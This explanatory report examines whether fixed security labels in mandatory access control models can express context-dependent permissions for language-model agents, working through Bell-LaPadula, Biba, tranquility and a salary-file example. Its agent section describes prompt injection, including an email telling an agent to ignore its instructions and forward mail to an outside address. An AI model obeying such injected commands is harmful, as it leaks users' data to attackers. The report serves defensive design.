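# Formal access-control models for AI agents: can fixed security labels express context-dependent permissions?

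## What are security labels, and how do they decide what an agent may do?

Access control determines which people and programs may use which files, messages and devices. Most everyday systems let owners decide, so whoever creates a document chooses its readers. Under mandatory access control (MAC), an administrator instead attaches a security label to every user, program and file, and the system decides each request by comparing labels under a rule that no user can switch off. The approach dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted one computer to hold documents at several levels of secrecy and serve people with different clearances.

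Software agents built on language models have renewed interest in security labels. Such an agent reads mail, opens files and sends messages for its user. The permissions it needs tend to depend on context, meaning anything besides the identity of the agent and of the file, such as the purpose, the date, the recipient and what the agent has already read. It isn't obvious that a fixed label can express these conditions. A language model also follows its instructions only with some probability. What an agent may do is a separate question from how likely it is to comply, and confusing the two causes a good deal of misunderstanding. Labels were designed to specify what a program may do, and the formalism makes most sense when read that way.

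### The parts of the model

In its barest form a MAC model is a tuple (S, O, λ_s, λ_o, dom).

- S is the set of subjects, the active parties that make requests. A subject is usually a running program that works for some person.
- O is the set of objects, the passive things that subjects ask for, such as files, messages and channels.
- λ_s is a function that gives every subject a label.
- λ_o is a function that gives every object a label.
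- dom, short for dominance, is a relation between labels. It holds when one label is at least as high as another, in a sense that needs some care.

A label consists of a sensitivity level from a ranked list, such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and a set of categories, which name projects or kinds of information. Subjects and objects use the same labels, so λ(x) denotes the label of either. A request names a subject s, an object o and an operation. Whether it is allowed depends only on λ(s), λ(o) and whether the operation is a read or a write.

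Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, worked out an early mathematical version at MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the US government. Their version keeps levels and categories in separate functions, so it uses four functions where two will do. It also tracks the system through a sequence of requests, decisions and states. Engineers often accept approximate answers, but Bell and LaPadula insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy" for secure systems.

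### Dominance

Take an office with two levels, Internal and Restricted (Restricted is the higher), and two categories, Pay and Health. One label dominates another, written x ≥ y, if its level is at least as high *and* its categories include all of the other's. Two levels and four possible sets of categories make eight labels. Four of them are enough to show how the relation behaves:

- A = (Internal, no categories), for the staff phone list
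- B = (Internal, {Pay}), for the handbook of pay scales
- C = (Restricted, {Pay}), for the salary file
- D = (Internal, {Health}), for the list of first-aiders

| Does the row dominate the column? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | no | no | yes |

Dominance is a partial order. Every label dominates itself (the diagonal of the table), and no two different labels dominate each other. Dominance is also transitive. C dominates B and B dominates A, so C dominates A. These properties hold for any number of levels and categories, because the ranking of levels and the inclusion of sets both have them, and dominance requires both.

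The order is partial because some pairs of labels, such as C and D, have no ranking. C has the higher level but lacks Health, so a payroll clerk with label C can't open the list of first-aiders, and a first-aider with label D can't open the salary file. A higher level doesn't make up for a missing category, because a high clearance shows only that a person is trustworthy, and categories limit that person to the kinds of information they need.

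### The rules for secrecy

Bell and LaPadula's names are attached to two rules, which Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, states in the form that most later writers use:

- No read up: s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- No write down: s may write o only if λ(o) ≥ λ(s).

"Write" here means adding to an object without reading it. A program must satisfy both rules to read an object and add to it, so it can do both only with objects at exactly its own label.

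The read rule stops people from opening files above their clearance. The write rule is less intuitive, but it is needed because programs can do things without their users' knowledge. In Sandhu's example, Tom has a private file that Dick may read and Harry may not. Harry gives Dick a text editor that also secretly copies Tom's file into a new one and grants Harry the right to read the copy. Dick has done nothing wrong, and the permission system has not malfunctioned, because the editor ran with Dick's rights and Dick was allowed to read the file. This kind of program is a Trojan horse.

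With labels added, Tom, Dick and the file are Secret, and Harry is Unclassified. If Dick runs the editor as a Secret subject, it can read the file but can only write at Secret or above, where Harry can't read. If Dick runs it as an Unclassified subject, it can't read the file. In general, whenever information passes from object o₁ through subject s to object o₂, the rules require λ(o₂) ≥ λ(s) ≥ λ(o₁), so the label of o₂ must dominate that of o₁. This remains true however many programs handle the information on the way, and whatever their authors intended.

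That guarantee has limits. If Harry also had a Secret clearance, the labels would not protect Tom, because they control flows between labels and not among people who share one. They also do not close covert channels, in which a program signals through something not meant for communication, such as how much memory it is using. Sandhu explains that the write rule applies to programs and not to human beings. A person with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo by logging in at the lower level, because the organisation trusts that person, but not software, to leave the secrets out.

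### The rules for integrity

The rules so far let an Unclassified program overwrite a Secret file, because writing to a higher level doesn't disclose what the file contains. Kenneth Biba addressed this problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) by giving everything a second label, for integrity, which records how far it can be trusted not to be corrupt. Secrecy levels reflect the damage that disclosure would do and integrity levels the damage that sabotage would do, so the two often differ. The date of payday, for example, isn't secret, but altering it would cause many problems.

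Write ω for the integrity label. Biba's strict policy reverses both of the secrecy rules:

- No read down: s may read o only if ω(o) ≥ ω(s).
- No write up: s may write o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

The write rule prevents direct sabotage, in which an untrusted program modifies trusted data. The read rule prevents the indirect kind, in which a trusted program takes in bad data and then does the damage itself. The MITRE report compares direct sabotage to an attack with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison in somebody's food. The proof mirrors the one for secrecy: if information passes from o₁ through s to o₂, then ω(o₂) ≤ ω(s) ≤ ω(o₁), so nothing of low integrity can ever reach an object of higher integrity. (All of this presumes that somebody assigned the levels sensibly to begin with.)

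Papers disagree about which way up to draw these orders, so a reader who moves between them can easily get a rule backwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on labelling the data that agents handle, places untrusted data above trusted data, so that every permitted flow goes upward. This report uses the older convention, in which a higher confidentiality label means more secret, a higher integrity label means more trustworthy, and information may move up in confidentiality and down in integrity. The choice doesn't affect which requests are allowed. Sandhu shows that the integrity order can be turned upside down and merged with the confidentiality order into a single structure without changing the answer to any request.

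### Combining information

Suppose a program reads both the handbook of pay scales (label B) and the list of first-aiders (label D) and writes a summary of the two. The summary needs a label, and neither B nor D will do, since each lacks a category that the other has. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the missing operation in 1976. The join of two labels, written ⊕, is the lowest label that dominates both. To compute it, take the higher of the two levels and the union of the categories:

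B ⊕ D = (max(Internal, Internal), {Pay} ∪ {Health}) = (Internal, {Pay, Health})

The label (Restricted, {Pay, Health}) also dominates B and D, but it would hide the summary from more people than necessary, which is why the definition requires the lowest label that dominates both. If the program had read the salary file instead of the handbook, the calculation would be C ⊕ D, and the level would rise to Restricted. In either case, a person with only the Pay category or only the Health category can't read the result. The corresponding downward operation, the meet, takes the lower level and the categories that both labels share. Integrity labels combine by the meet, so mixing trusted and untrusted material produces an untrusted result.

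A lattice is a partial order in which every pair of labels has a join and a meet. Denning's argument for using one rests mostly on consistency. If a program may copy data from label a to label b, and then from b to c, a rule against copying it directly from a to c achieves nothing, so the direct flow must be permitted too. If a program may combine data labeled a and b, data with either label must be allowed to flow to the label of the result. With a finite number of labels and one bottom label for public information, these requirements make the labels a lattice.

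Each new category doubles the number of possible labels, but real systems use few of them. Sandhu cites a lattice, based on common military practice, with four levels and eight categories. These allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which the lattice used 21.

### What "mandatory" means

Access control is called discretionary or mandatory depending on who can change the outcome. Under *discretionary* access control, the everyday kind, a file's owner can grant access to anybody, and so can any program that runs with the owner's rights. This makes it very hard to predict where a permission will end up. Denning cites a proof by Harrison and colleagues that, for systems of this type in general, no procedure can always determine whether a right will eventually leak to a given program. Under *mandatory* access control, an administrator assigns the labels, the comparison applies to everyone, and owners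 can't waive it. Owners can still restrict access further with their own lists of readers, because both of Bell and LaPadula's rules use "only if", which makes passing the comparison necessary for access but not sufficient. Designers usually also assume that labels don't change while the system runs, a requirement known as tranquility.

Something other than the program making the requests must enforce a rule of this kind. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) recommended that the Air Force build a reference monitor, a mechanism outside the subject that checks its attempts to reach objects. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

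These requirements are hard to meet. Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but that confinement lapsed whenever the program called on the operating system for input or output, which broke the requirement that the check always run. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

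### Language-model agents as subjects

Costa and colleagues describe a current AI agent as a language model combined with a set of tools. The model takes in text and produces text, and the tools are ordinary functions for jobs like searching a mailbox or sending a message. The model can request a tool call, with arguments it has chosen, but only the surrounding software can carry out the request or refuse it. The software adds the result to the conversation history and sends the history back to the model, and this loop continues until the model produces a final answer. The text that a model can take in at one time is its context window.

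A reference monitor fits naturally between the model's request and the execution of the tool. The way the context window gets filled is a strong reason to want one. The developer's instructions, the user's task and the contents of every email and web page that the tools have fetched all reach the model as one long string. Markers show where each part came from, but only training, not enforcement, leads the model to give each part its proper weight. If a fetched page contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may obey it, which is known as prompt injection. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of those emails contains a command for the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

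A request from an agent is therefore poor evidence of what its user wants, because the monitor receives the same tool call whether the user or an attacker prompted it. This resembles the case of Dick's text editor, but attacking an agent is easier. Harry had to write a malicious program and get Dick to run it, while an agent's attacker only has to write something the agent will read. Costa and colleagues point out that models also misread their users' intentions and call tools needlessly, even when none of the data is malicious.

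One response is to train the model to resist injected commands, or to filter what it reads, so that bad requests become less likely. A reference monitor refuses to carry out a bad request but doesn't make one less likely. A model that has been told never to leak files is still not a reference monitor, at least by Anderson's standard, because nobody can analyse it completely and the text it reads can change what it does. The cautious approach is to treat the agent as Sandhu treats every program, and assume that anything it has read may end up in anything it writes.

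### The salary file

Suppose an office agent may send the salary file only if the recipient is the outside firm that runs the payroll, it is payroll day, and the HR manager has asked for the file to be sent. No web page that the agent reads may cause it to send the file.

To put this into labels, let f be the salary file, with label C = (Restricted, {Pay}). Let g be the agent and p the channel to the payroll firm. Sending the file means reading f and writing to p, so the secrecy rules allow it only if

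λ(g) ≥ λ(f) and λ(p) ≥ λ(g).

It follows that p must dominate f. An administrator who wants the payroll run to work will give the channel label C, and the agent label C too, and then both conditions hold. An administrator who regards the firm as an outsider will give the channel label A, and then no label for the agent can satisfy both conditions. Assume that the owner's own permissions raise no objection. The outcomes are these:

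| Situation | What the office wants | Channel has label C | Channel has label A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll day, HR manager has asked | send | allow | refuse |
| Payroll day, nobody has asked | don't send | allow | refuse |
| Another day, HR manager has asked | don't send | allow | refuse |
| Another day, nobody has asked | don't send | allow | refuse |

Neither column of answers matches what the office wants. Label A is right in three of the four situations but blocks the payroll transfer. Label C permits that transfer, but it also permits it on every other day of the year. The office then has to rely on the agent probably holding back when it should, because the label no longer restricts what it may do. Adding levels or categories wouldn't help as long as each party's label stays fixed. The two conditions depend only on λ(f), λ(g) and λ(p), so they can't vary with the date or the request,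 as the permission the office wants does.

Fixed labels handle the clause about web pages better, though they are stricter than it requires. The office can give the payroll channel and the salary file high integrity and web pages low integrity. If the agent has high integrity, the rule against reading down keeps it off the web altogether. If it has low integrity, it can browse, but the rule against writing up bars it from the payroll channel. Either way, no web page can cause the sending, but the rules also block harmless paths from the web to the channel. An agent that had only looked up the weather would be barred from sending the file, just like one that had read a planted command, so with fixed labels no single agent can both browse the web and send the file.

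Everything above assumes that labels don't change. But an administrator could raise the channel's label on the morning of payroll day and lower it that night, or the system could lower the agent's integrity label only after the agent opens a web page. Whether such labels still count as fixed, and what happens to the proofs if they don't, depends on how strictly one interprets tranquility, the restriction on changing labels.

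## What does it mean for labels to be fixed, and what is lost when they change?

Someone who calls a security label fixed, or immutable, could be making any of three claims:

- No program can change a label by itself.
- Nobody, not even the administrator, can change a label while the system is running.
- Nobody can ever change a label.

If the administrator can relabel files at any time, only the claim about programs is true. If the administrator has to shut the system down first, the claim about running systems is also true. If nobody can ever change a label, the salary file stays Restricted even after everyone listed in it has died.

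Bell and LaPadula allowed some labels to change. Their 1973 report starts by assuming that no label needs to change, and the first version of their security theorem requires every label to stay the same at each step. But a revised theorem in the same report lets a subject's clearance go up and an object's classification go down, and they concluded that a system could allow both "without security compromise". In a 1974 sequel, Bell gave each subject a second label, its current level, which can't exceed its clearance. A subject, such as a program, can ask to change its current level, and the system checks the request against the objects that the subject has open. Every change still had to go through a rule that the system enforces, because the proofs don't apply to a system whose rules a program can get around.

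Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, distinguished two versions of tranquility. Under strong tranquility, the labels of objects don't change after the system's initial state. Under weak tranquility, they change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly asks. Later writers usually apply both terms to subjects as well, and define weak tranquility as allowing only label changes that don't break the security policy. If an authorised officer makes a bad decision to change a label, the change satisfies Bell's definition of weak tranquility but may well fail the later one.

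### System Z

Bell's definitions came out of a dispute over whether the model's test for security was adequate. In the model, a state records which objects each subject has open, which objects each subject has permission to open, and all the labels. A state counts as secure if every open access obeys the rules against reading up and writing down and has a recorded permission. The Basic Security Theorem follows by induction. If the first state is secure and no step leads from a secure state to an insecure one, every state the system reaches is secure.

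McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, described a system that meets this standard and protects nothing. System Z has only one kind of step. Take the office with the salary file, where A is the lowest label and the file has label C:

1. A program with label A asks to read the salary file. No program has anything open yet, so the current state is secure.
2. System Z lowers every label in the office, on programs and files alike, to A.
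3. It records a permission for the program to read the file.
4. It opens the file for the program.

The new state passes the whole test. The program's label dominates the file's because both are now A, no program can write down because nothing has a lower label, and the permission is on record. The same reasoning applies to every later request, so System Z is always secure by the model's definition, even though any program can read any file by requesting it.

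The file still contains the same salaries, and only its label has changed. The test can't detect the change because it compares labels within a single state, not with their earlier values.

McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves. McLean's 1985 paper, *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, had already shown how little the theorem establishes. Marvin Schaefer, another security researcher, suggested reversing the write rule so that programs may copy secrets into public files, and challenged McLean to prove the theorem for the reversed rule. McLean did so without difficulty. The same proof works for practically any definition of a secure state because it relies on induction alone.

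Some defenders of the model answered that it had always implicitly included tranquility, which System Z violates. McLean replied that the 1976 version, which applied the model to the Multics operating system, doesn't mention tranquility and includes a rule that violates it. McLean thought this was understandable, since a model without any label changes "would be too confining to be practical".

Bell made two main points in reply. First, Bell argued that the model defines security as three specific properties, and that it was never claimed to capture everything people mean by the word. Designers who don't want a mass downgrade can add tranquility to the definition, a principle Bell traced to the 1973 report. Second, Bell argued that some designers do want a mass downgrade, and gave the example of a computer that forward observers carry on their backs. If the enemy is about to capture it, the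 machine overwrites every file and then regrades the emptied files to Unclassified. The model represents the regrading but not the overwriting.

McLean was right that a system with such a step meets the model's definition, and Bell agreed. But Bell also fairly objected that one counterexample doesn't rule out every definition based on states. For example, if each state also recorded every file's original label, a test could compare it with the current one and catch System Z.

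The backpack computer seems to me^ more instructive than either point.

The downgrade is sensible after the machine has overwritten the files but disastrous before then. The labels are the same before and after, so somebody has to know whether the files are empty.

### Which way a label can safely move

Adding times to the earlier proof about flows shows why labels need to hold still. Suppose that s reads o₁ at time 1 and writes to o₂ at time 2, and let the subscript on λ give the time. The rules require

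λ₁(s) ≥ λ₁(o₁) and λ₂(o₂) ≥ λ₂(s).

The proof that λ₂(o₂) ≥ λ₁(o₁) requires the intermediate step λ₂(s) ≥ λ₁(s). This step holds if the label of s is fixed, because the two sides are equal, and also if the label only rises. If the label falls between the read and the write, the step fails, and the program can copy what it has read to a lower level. Lowering the label of o₂ after time 2 causes a similar problem, because people can then read what the rules previously kept from them.

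This makes the revised theorem of 1973 look odd, since it allows objects' classifications to be lowered. Lowering a file's label keeps every existing access legal, which was all the theorem required, but it also allows new readers. Bell's version of the System Z step lowers the files' labels and leaves the clearances unchanged, so it satisfies the revised theorem's conditions.

Allowing a program to lower its current level leaves a related gap. A program could read the salary file at label C, close it, ask to drop to A, and write the salaries into the staff phone list. It never has both files open at once, so every state counts as secure. McLean observed that this arrangement makes sense only if programs forget what they have read when their level changes. A language-model agent remembers through its context window and saved notes. Its label could therefore drop safely if the surrounding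 software cleared the window and blocked access to the notes, which amounts to starting a new agent.

McLean's own repair forbids a single step from both changing labels and opening files, but it still lets a file's label be lowered while nobody has the file open. A version of System Z could therefore lower the label in one step and open the file in the next, if the owner's permission was already in place. McLean admitted that this freedom could lead to breaches, and that the repaired model needed something like a security officer.

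### Labels that rise

ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built in California in the late 1960s, labelled new files automatically. In *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, Weissman called the method a high-water mark, after the ring that shows how full a bathtub has been.

When a user logged in, the session received a fixed clearance, made up of the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels and the categories that they shared. The system also kept a running label H for the session, which started at the bottom. Each time the session opened a file f, the system updated H to the join

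H ⊕ λ(f).

Opening a file could raise H, up to the session's clearance, but nothing could lower it. Any new file took H as its label, so users didn't have to judge how secret their own work was. The office had to trust the system software to keep the history, and had to trust that whoever labelled the existing files had done so correctly.

ADEPT-50 guaranteed that a new file's label dominated the labels of everything the session had opened, but the guarantee didn't cover existing files. ADEPT-50 compared those with the session's fixed clearance instead of H, so a session could read a Secret file and then write into an existing Unclassified one. A stricter design makes H the subject's own label and applies both secrecy rules to it. Because H only rises, the label of any file the subject writes to must then dominate the labels of everything it has already read, so the flow guarantee still holds.

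Weissman acknowledged that the scheme tended to overclassify files created late in a session. Schaefer, who later challenged McLean, had worked on ADEPT-50 and travelled to the Pentagon every week to help its users. He recalled in his memoir, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, that they found the policy "confusing and frustrating". They would create or edit a file, close it, and discover that their colleagues couldn't open it. The file's label had risen to the join of the labels on every file opened in the session. Its list of permitted users had shrunk to the people who were on all of those files' lists, and soon only one person was left.

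A short trace shows how quickly this can happen under the stricter design. Suppose the office agent has clearance for everything and starts with label A. It may need to write to the phone list (label A), the pay-scale handbook (B), the payroll channel (C) and the list of first-aiders (D).

| The agent reads | Its label becomes | It can still write to |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | (Internal, no categories) | all four |
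| the phone list | (Internal, no categories) | all four |
| the handbook of pay scales | (Internal, {Pay}) | the handbook and the payroll channel |
| the list of first-aiders | (Internal, {Pay, Health}) | none of the four |
| the salary file | (Restricted, {Pay, Health}) | none of the four |

By the end, the agent can read everything in the office but can send information to almost nobody. It could no longer use the payroll channel even before it had read anything Restricted, because two Internal documents had given it two categories and no destination had both. If the agent had sent the payroll before opening the list of first-aiders, the rules would have allowed it.

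Each rise either lifts the level or adds a category, so this label can rise three times at most. With four levels and eight categories, the maximum is eleven rises. An agent that reads a few hundred emails has plenty of chances to reach that maximum. Researchers have since measured how much rising labels hinder language-model agents.

Letting the labels of existing files float as well creates a different problem. Suppose that writing to an Internal file raises its label to the writer's. A program that has read the salary file writes to an empty Internal file only if a certain colleague earns more than £50,000. Someone with label A then tries to open that file, and if access is refused, they learn that the colleague earns more than that. This leaks one bit of the salary file even though labels only moved upward. It is safer to let the labels of subjects float and keep those of files fixed.

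### Integrity labels that fall

The low-water-mark policy in Biba's 1977 report on integrity applies the same idea in reverse. When s reads o, the integrity label of s becomes the meet of ω(s) and ω(o), so it can only go down. The subject can still write only to objects whose integrity labels its own label dominates. The office has to trust the monitor and whoever assigned the data's integrity labels. Biba's guarantee still holds, because a program that has read low-integrity data can no longer write to anything of higher integrity than that data.

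A low-water mark restricts the office agent less than the strict policy, under which a high-integrity agent can't open a web page at all. The agent can run the payroll and then browse, but if it browses first, it can't run the payroll afterwards.

LOMAC, which Timothy Fraser presented in 2000, brought the policy to Linux with two levels of integrity. System files were high and the network was low, so a process that read from the network could no longer modify system files. The known weakness of such designs is self-revocation, in which a process loses access to a file while using it. Ordinary software is written on the assumption that permissions will last, so it tends to handle this badly.

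### Letting somebody move labels back

Water marks change labels only in the more restrictive direction. If nothing moves the labels back, information accumulates at the highest confidentiality levels and the lowest integrity levels, and people can no longer work. Declassification is the authorised lowering of a confidentiality label, as when an HR manager strips the names from the salary file and publishes the averages. Endorsement is the authorised raising of an integrity label, as when a clerk checks the bank details on a web form and accepts them. Both people deliberately invalidate a step in the proof because they know something that the labels don't record.

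The oldest way to permit this is the trusted subject. In 1974 Bell exempted certain subjects from the write rule, provided someone first showed that they would not commit the kind of compromise the rule exists to prevent. Bell later explained that the idea came from difficulties with a secure UNIX prototype at MITRE, for which the original write rule was too simple.

A trusted subject can move information down as well as up, and its own logic determines when. The flow proof still holds along any path that avoids trusted subjects, but elsewhere the guarantee is only as good as the demonstration that those subjects can be trusted. The exemption also covers everything the subject can read, so a program that the office trusts to publish pay statistics can leak health records too if its clearance lets it read them. It is hard to see how anyone could supply the required demonstration for a language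 model, whose behaviour depends on the text it reads.

Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov, at MIT, divided up this trust in their decentralised label model of 1997. They had in mind people who share data without trusting each other or a common administrator. A label in their model is a set of policies, each of which names an owner and the readers whom that owner permits. A person needs to be on every owner's list to read the data. Suppose that the pay office and the health office both contribute to a summary with this label:

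{pay office: clerk, HR manager; health office: nurse, HR manager}

Only the HR manager is on both lists. When a program combines data, the result carries all the policies of its sources, so the join of two labels is the union of their policies. Any program may tighten a label by adding a policy or removing a reader. Loosening a label takes an explicit operation with an owner's authority, and it affects only that owner's policy. The pay office could add the nurse to its own list, and the nurse could then read the summary. It couldn't give the clerk access, because the clerk isn't on the health office's list.

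Each owner has to trust the code that runs with its authority, and everyone has to trust the compiler and the system that track the labels. In return, an owner's restrictions stay on the data, and on everything derived from it, until code with that owner's authority removes them.

### Who knows that it is payroll day?

If an administrator raises the payroll channel's label from A to C on the morning of payroll day and lowers it again that night, strong tranquility no longer holds. Weak tranquility can still hold if the policy authorises both changes and the administrator makes them carefully. For instance, if a copy of the salary file is still in the outgoing queue when the label is lowered, the administrator has accidentally declassified it.

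A scheduling program could take over the job if it reads a clock and a calendar that the agent can't alter. The HR manager's request could also count if it arrives through a login or a signature that the system can check. The water marks work for a similar reason, because the monitor carries out every read and doesn't need the agent to report what it has read.

The purpose of a message is harder to establish. Suppose the agent tries to send the salary file and states that the transfer is for the payroll run. If the channel's label depends on that statement, an attacker can change the label by planting an email that leads the agent to make it, and the office again relies on the agent's compliance. Asking a second language model to judge the purpose moves the decision out of the agent, but that model can be wrong too. A label can follow context only if the context is determined by something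 that the office trusts and the agent can't persuade.

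## Which permissions can fixed labels express?

If labels never change, strong tranquility holds, the flow proofs have no exceptions, and we can work out exactly which permissions labels can express. The permissions can be written as a table that lists whether each subject may read each object and whether it may write to it. Labels express the table if the secrecy rules allow every request the table allows and refuse every request it refuses. The second condition is needed because giving everything the same label would satisfy the first for any table.

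### Tables of reads

Here is a table for three people and three files. Each person may read two of the files.

| | Handbook of pay scales | Salary file | List of first-aiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | yes | yes | no |
| First-aider | yes | no | yes |
| Auditor | no | yes | yes |

Sensitivity levels alone can't express this table. If access depended only on levels, a person with a higher level could read everything that a person with a lower level could. In the table, each person can read something that each of the others can't.

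Categories solve the problem if everything is at one level and each file has its own category. Each file's label contains only that file's category, and each person's label contains the categories of all the files the person may read. The clerk's label is then {handbook, salary file}, which includes {salary file} but not {first-aiders}.

The same method works for any table of read permissions. Let λ(o) = {o} for each object o, and let λ(s) be the set of objects that the table lets subject s read. One label dominates another when it contains every element of the other, so the read rule lets s read o exactly when the table does. A table with n objects therefore needs at most n categories.

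Levels are convenient but unnecessary, because categories alone can express the same permissions. *The order-theoretical foundation for data flow security* (Logrippo, 2024) replaces each level with a set of categories, one for that level and one for every level below it. The salary file's label, (Restricted, {Pay}), becomes {Internal, Restricted, Pay}, and every comparison between labels gives the same result as before.

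The construction for reads is a little disappointing because each person's label just copies their row of the table. With ordinary labels, an office that adds a second salary file can give it the same label as the first, and everyone cleared to read the first file can then read the new one. If each file has its own category, however, an administrator has to relabel everyone who should be able to read the new file, so the labels are no longer fixed.

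### Reads and writes together

Write permissions make the problem harder because they let information pass through several subjects. The permissions form a graph with an arrow from o to s if s may read o, and from s to o if s may write to o, so the arrows show which way information can move. Both secrecy rules then require λ(y) ≥ λ(x) for every arrow from x to y.

A chain is a series of arrows joined end to end. The table has a missing shortcut if a chain leads from an object to a subject that may not read the object directly, or from a subject to an object that the subject may not write to directly.

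Fixed labels can express a table if and only if it has no missing shortcuts.

To prove the "only if" part, suppose that some labels express the table, and take a chain x₀ → x₁ → … → xₙ that has a subject at one end and an object at the other. The table allows every arrow in the chain, so the labels must satisfy

λ(xₙ) ≥ … ≥ λ(x₁) ≥ λ(x₀).

Dominance is transitive, so λ(xₙ) ≥ λ(x₀), and the rules allow direct access from x₀ to xₙ. Since the labels express the table, the table must allow it too.

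To prove the "if" part, suppose the table has no missing shortcuts. Label each x with the set L(x), which contains x and everything from which a chain leads to x.

- If the table allows the arrow x → y, then anything that can reach x can also reach y by one more arrow. So L(y) includes L(x), and the rules allow the access.
- If the rules allow the access from x to y, then L(y) includes L(x). Since x belongs to L(x), it also belongs to L(y), so a chain leads from x to y. The table has no missing shortcuts, so it allows the access.

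A table of reads is a special case because all its arrows run from objects to subjects. No chain has more than one arrow, so no shortcut can be missing.

Logrippo's labels L(x) record everything whose data can reach x. Rushby (1992) had already proved a similar result for security domains, which are groups of users or programs, in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. He showed that fixed labels can express a policy on flows between domains exactly when the policy is transitive, and credited Denning with reaching essentially the same finding in 1976.

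Tables designed without labels in mind can easily fail the test. *Multi-level access control, directed graphs and partial orders in flow control* (Logrippo, 2018) gives an invented example with five subjects, five objects and 12 permissions. Subject S1 may read O1 and write to O2, and S2 may read O2 but not O1, so the shortcut from O1 to S2 is missing. Filling in all the missing shortcuts brings the total to 25 of 50 possible permissions, and any labels that allow the original 12 must allow all 25.

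Logrippo considers the extra permissions harmless, assuming that if any of x's data can reach y, all of it can. Under that assumption, S2 could already get the contents of O1 through O2. Logrippo therefore adds the missing direct permissions first and can conclude that every network has a system of labels, while Rushby concludes that only transitive policies do.

That is a cautious way to work out where secrets might end up. Using the resulting labels to decide requests is less cautious, because they grant direct access that somebody may have withheld for a reason.

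### Sending only after redaction

One good reason to withhold direct access is that a program along the chain changes the data. Suppose the office agent g may send pay statistics to an outside channel q, but may not read the salary file f. A redaction program r reads f and writes a copy c without the names. The agent reads c and writes to q. These four permissions require

λ(q) ≥ λ(g) ≥ λ(c) ≥ λ(r) ≥ λ(f).

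Therefore λ(g) ≥ λ(f), so the agent may also read the original and send it. No choice of levels and categories avoids this, because the rules compare only labels, regardless of what r removes.

Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, and the header goes through a bypass because network switches have to read it. Nothing may go straight from the plaintext side to the network side. Fixed labels that allow the two indirect routes also allow the direct one.

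Rushby's solution was to change the definition of security. Under the standard definition, known as noninterference, the plaintext side must have no effect on what the network side observes. A system fails this test if deleting all of the plaintext side's actions changes the network side's observations, as it does in the encryption device. Rushby adopted Haigh and Young's definition, which deletes an action only if no suitable action by an intermediary follows it. This definition can express the encryption policy, but fixed labels alone can't enforce that policy.

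A system can also keep labels and split the intermediary in two. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (Logrippo, 2025) describes a company whose sales data flows from shops through processing centres to two analysis centres. A trusted program at one analysis centre compiles statistics without the shops' names and passes them to a separate part of the centre. That part's label contains only its own name, and it may send the statistics to the centre that places orders. The labels stop sales data from reaching the ordering centre, but they don't cover the step from sales data to statistics, which depends on a trusted subject, as the declassification of the salary file did.

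Splitting data by kind also keeps labels useful when data flows in a loop. Parties that can all reach one another must share a label, so in one of Logrippo's networks, adding a single flow reduces the number of different labels among eight parties from five to three. Orders and bills often travel in opposite directions between the same companies. Treating them as separate kinds of data, each with its own labels, avoids the loop.

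### One session for each context

Some permissions depend on context, but fixed labels for an agent and a channel produce the same access decision in every context, as the payroll example showed.

The office can get around this by running one session of the agent for each context and treating each session as a separate subject with its own fixed label. People with a Secret clearance do something similar when they log in at a lower level.

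For the salary file, the conditions are that it is payroll day and that the HR manager has asked for the transfer. Give every session, the salary file and the payroll channel the same secrecy label, (Restricted, {Pay}). Then create two integrity categories, Payday and Asked, and give both to the salary file and the channel. Each session gets the categories for the conditions that hold in its context. Web pages have no integrity categories. Biba's strict rules then give these results:

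| Context of the session | Integrity categories | Read the salary file? | Send to the payroll firm? | Read web pages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll day, HR manager has asked | {Payday, Asked} | yes | yes | no |
| Payroll day, nobody has asked | {Payday} | yes | no | no |
| Another day, HR manager has asked | {Asked} | yes | no | no |
| Another day, nobody has asked | none | yes | no | yes |

The agent can now send the file only when the office wants it to, and no label ever changes. The one session that can send the file can't read web pages, so no web page can make the agent send it. The two middle sessions can't read web pages either, which is stricter than necessary. The office could let them by giving them no integrity categories.

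The result about missing shortcuts still applies, because sessions are subjects like any others. Suppose the browsing session and the sending session share a notes file that both can read and write. A chain then leads from the browsing session through the notes and the sending session to the payroll channel. Labels that allow the sharing must also let the browsing session write to the channel.

The sending session may leave notes for the browsing session, but not the other way round. If an agent running payroll remembers what it read on the web last week, it still counts as one subject in the flow proof.

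k yes-or-no conditions create 2ᵏ possible contexts, so ten conditions could require 1,024 sessions and twenty more than a million. But contexts with identical permissions can share a session, so the payroll example needs only two if the agent may browse whenever it can't send.

Administrators don't have to write out all these sessions if each condition only adds a requirement. They can create one category for each of the k conditions and attach to each object the categories for the conditions it requires. If T is the set of conditions that hold and Q is the set the object requires, the session may write to the object exactly when T contains every condition in Q. For writes, these are integrity categories, as in the table above. Secrecy categories work the same way for reads.

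Other kinds of condition need more categories:

- If some objects require a condition and others require its absence, the office needs a category for each, which makes at most 2k.
- If a request from either the HR manager or the finance director is enough, "one of them has asked" needs its own category, because comparing sets can only check that every requirement holds.
- Restrictions on recipients don't need extra sessions, since each recipient can have a separate channel with its own label.

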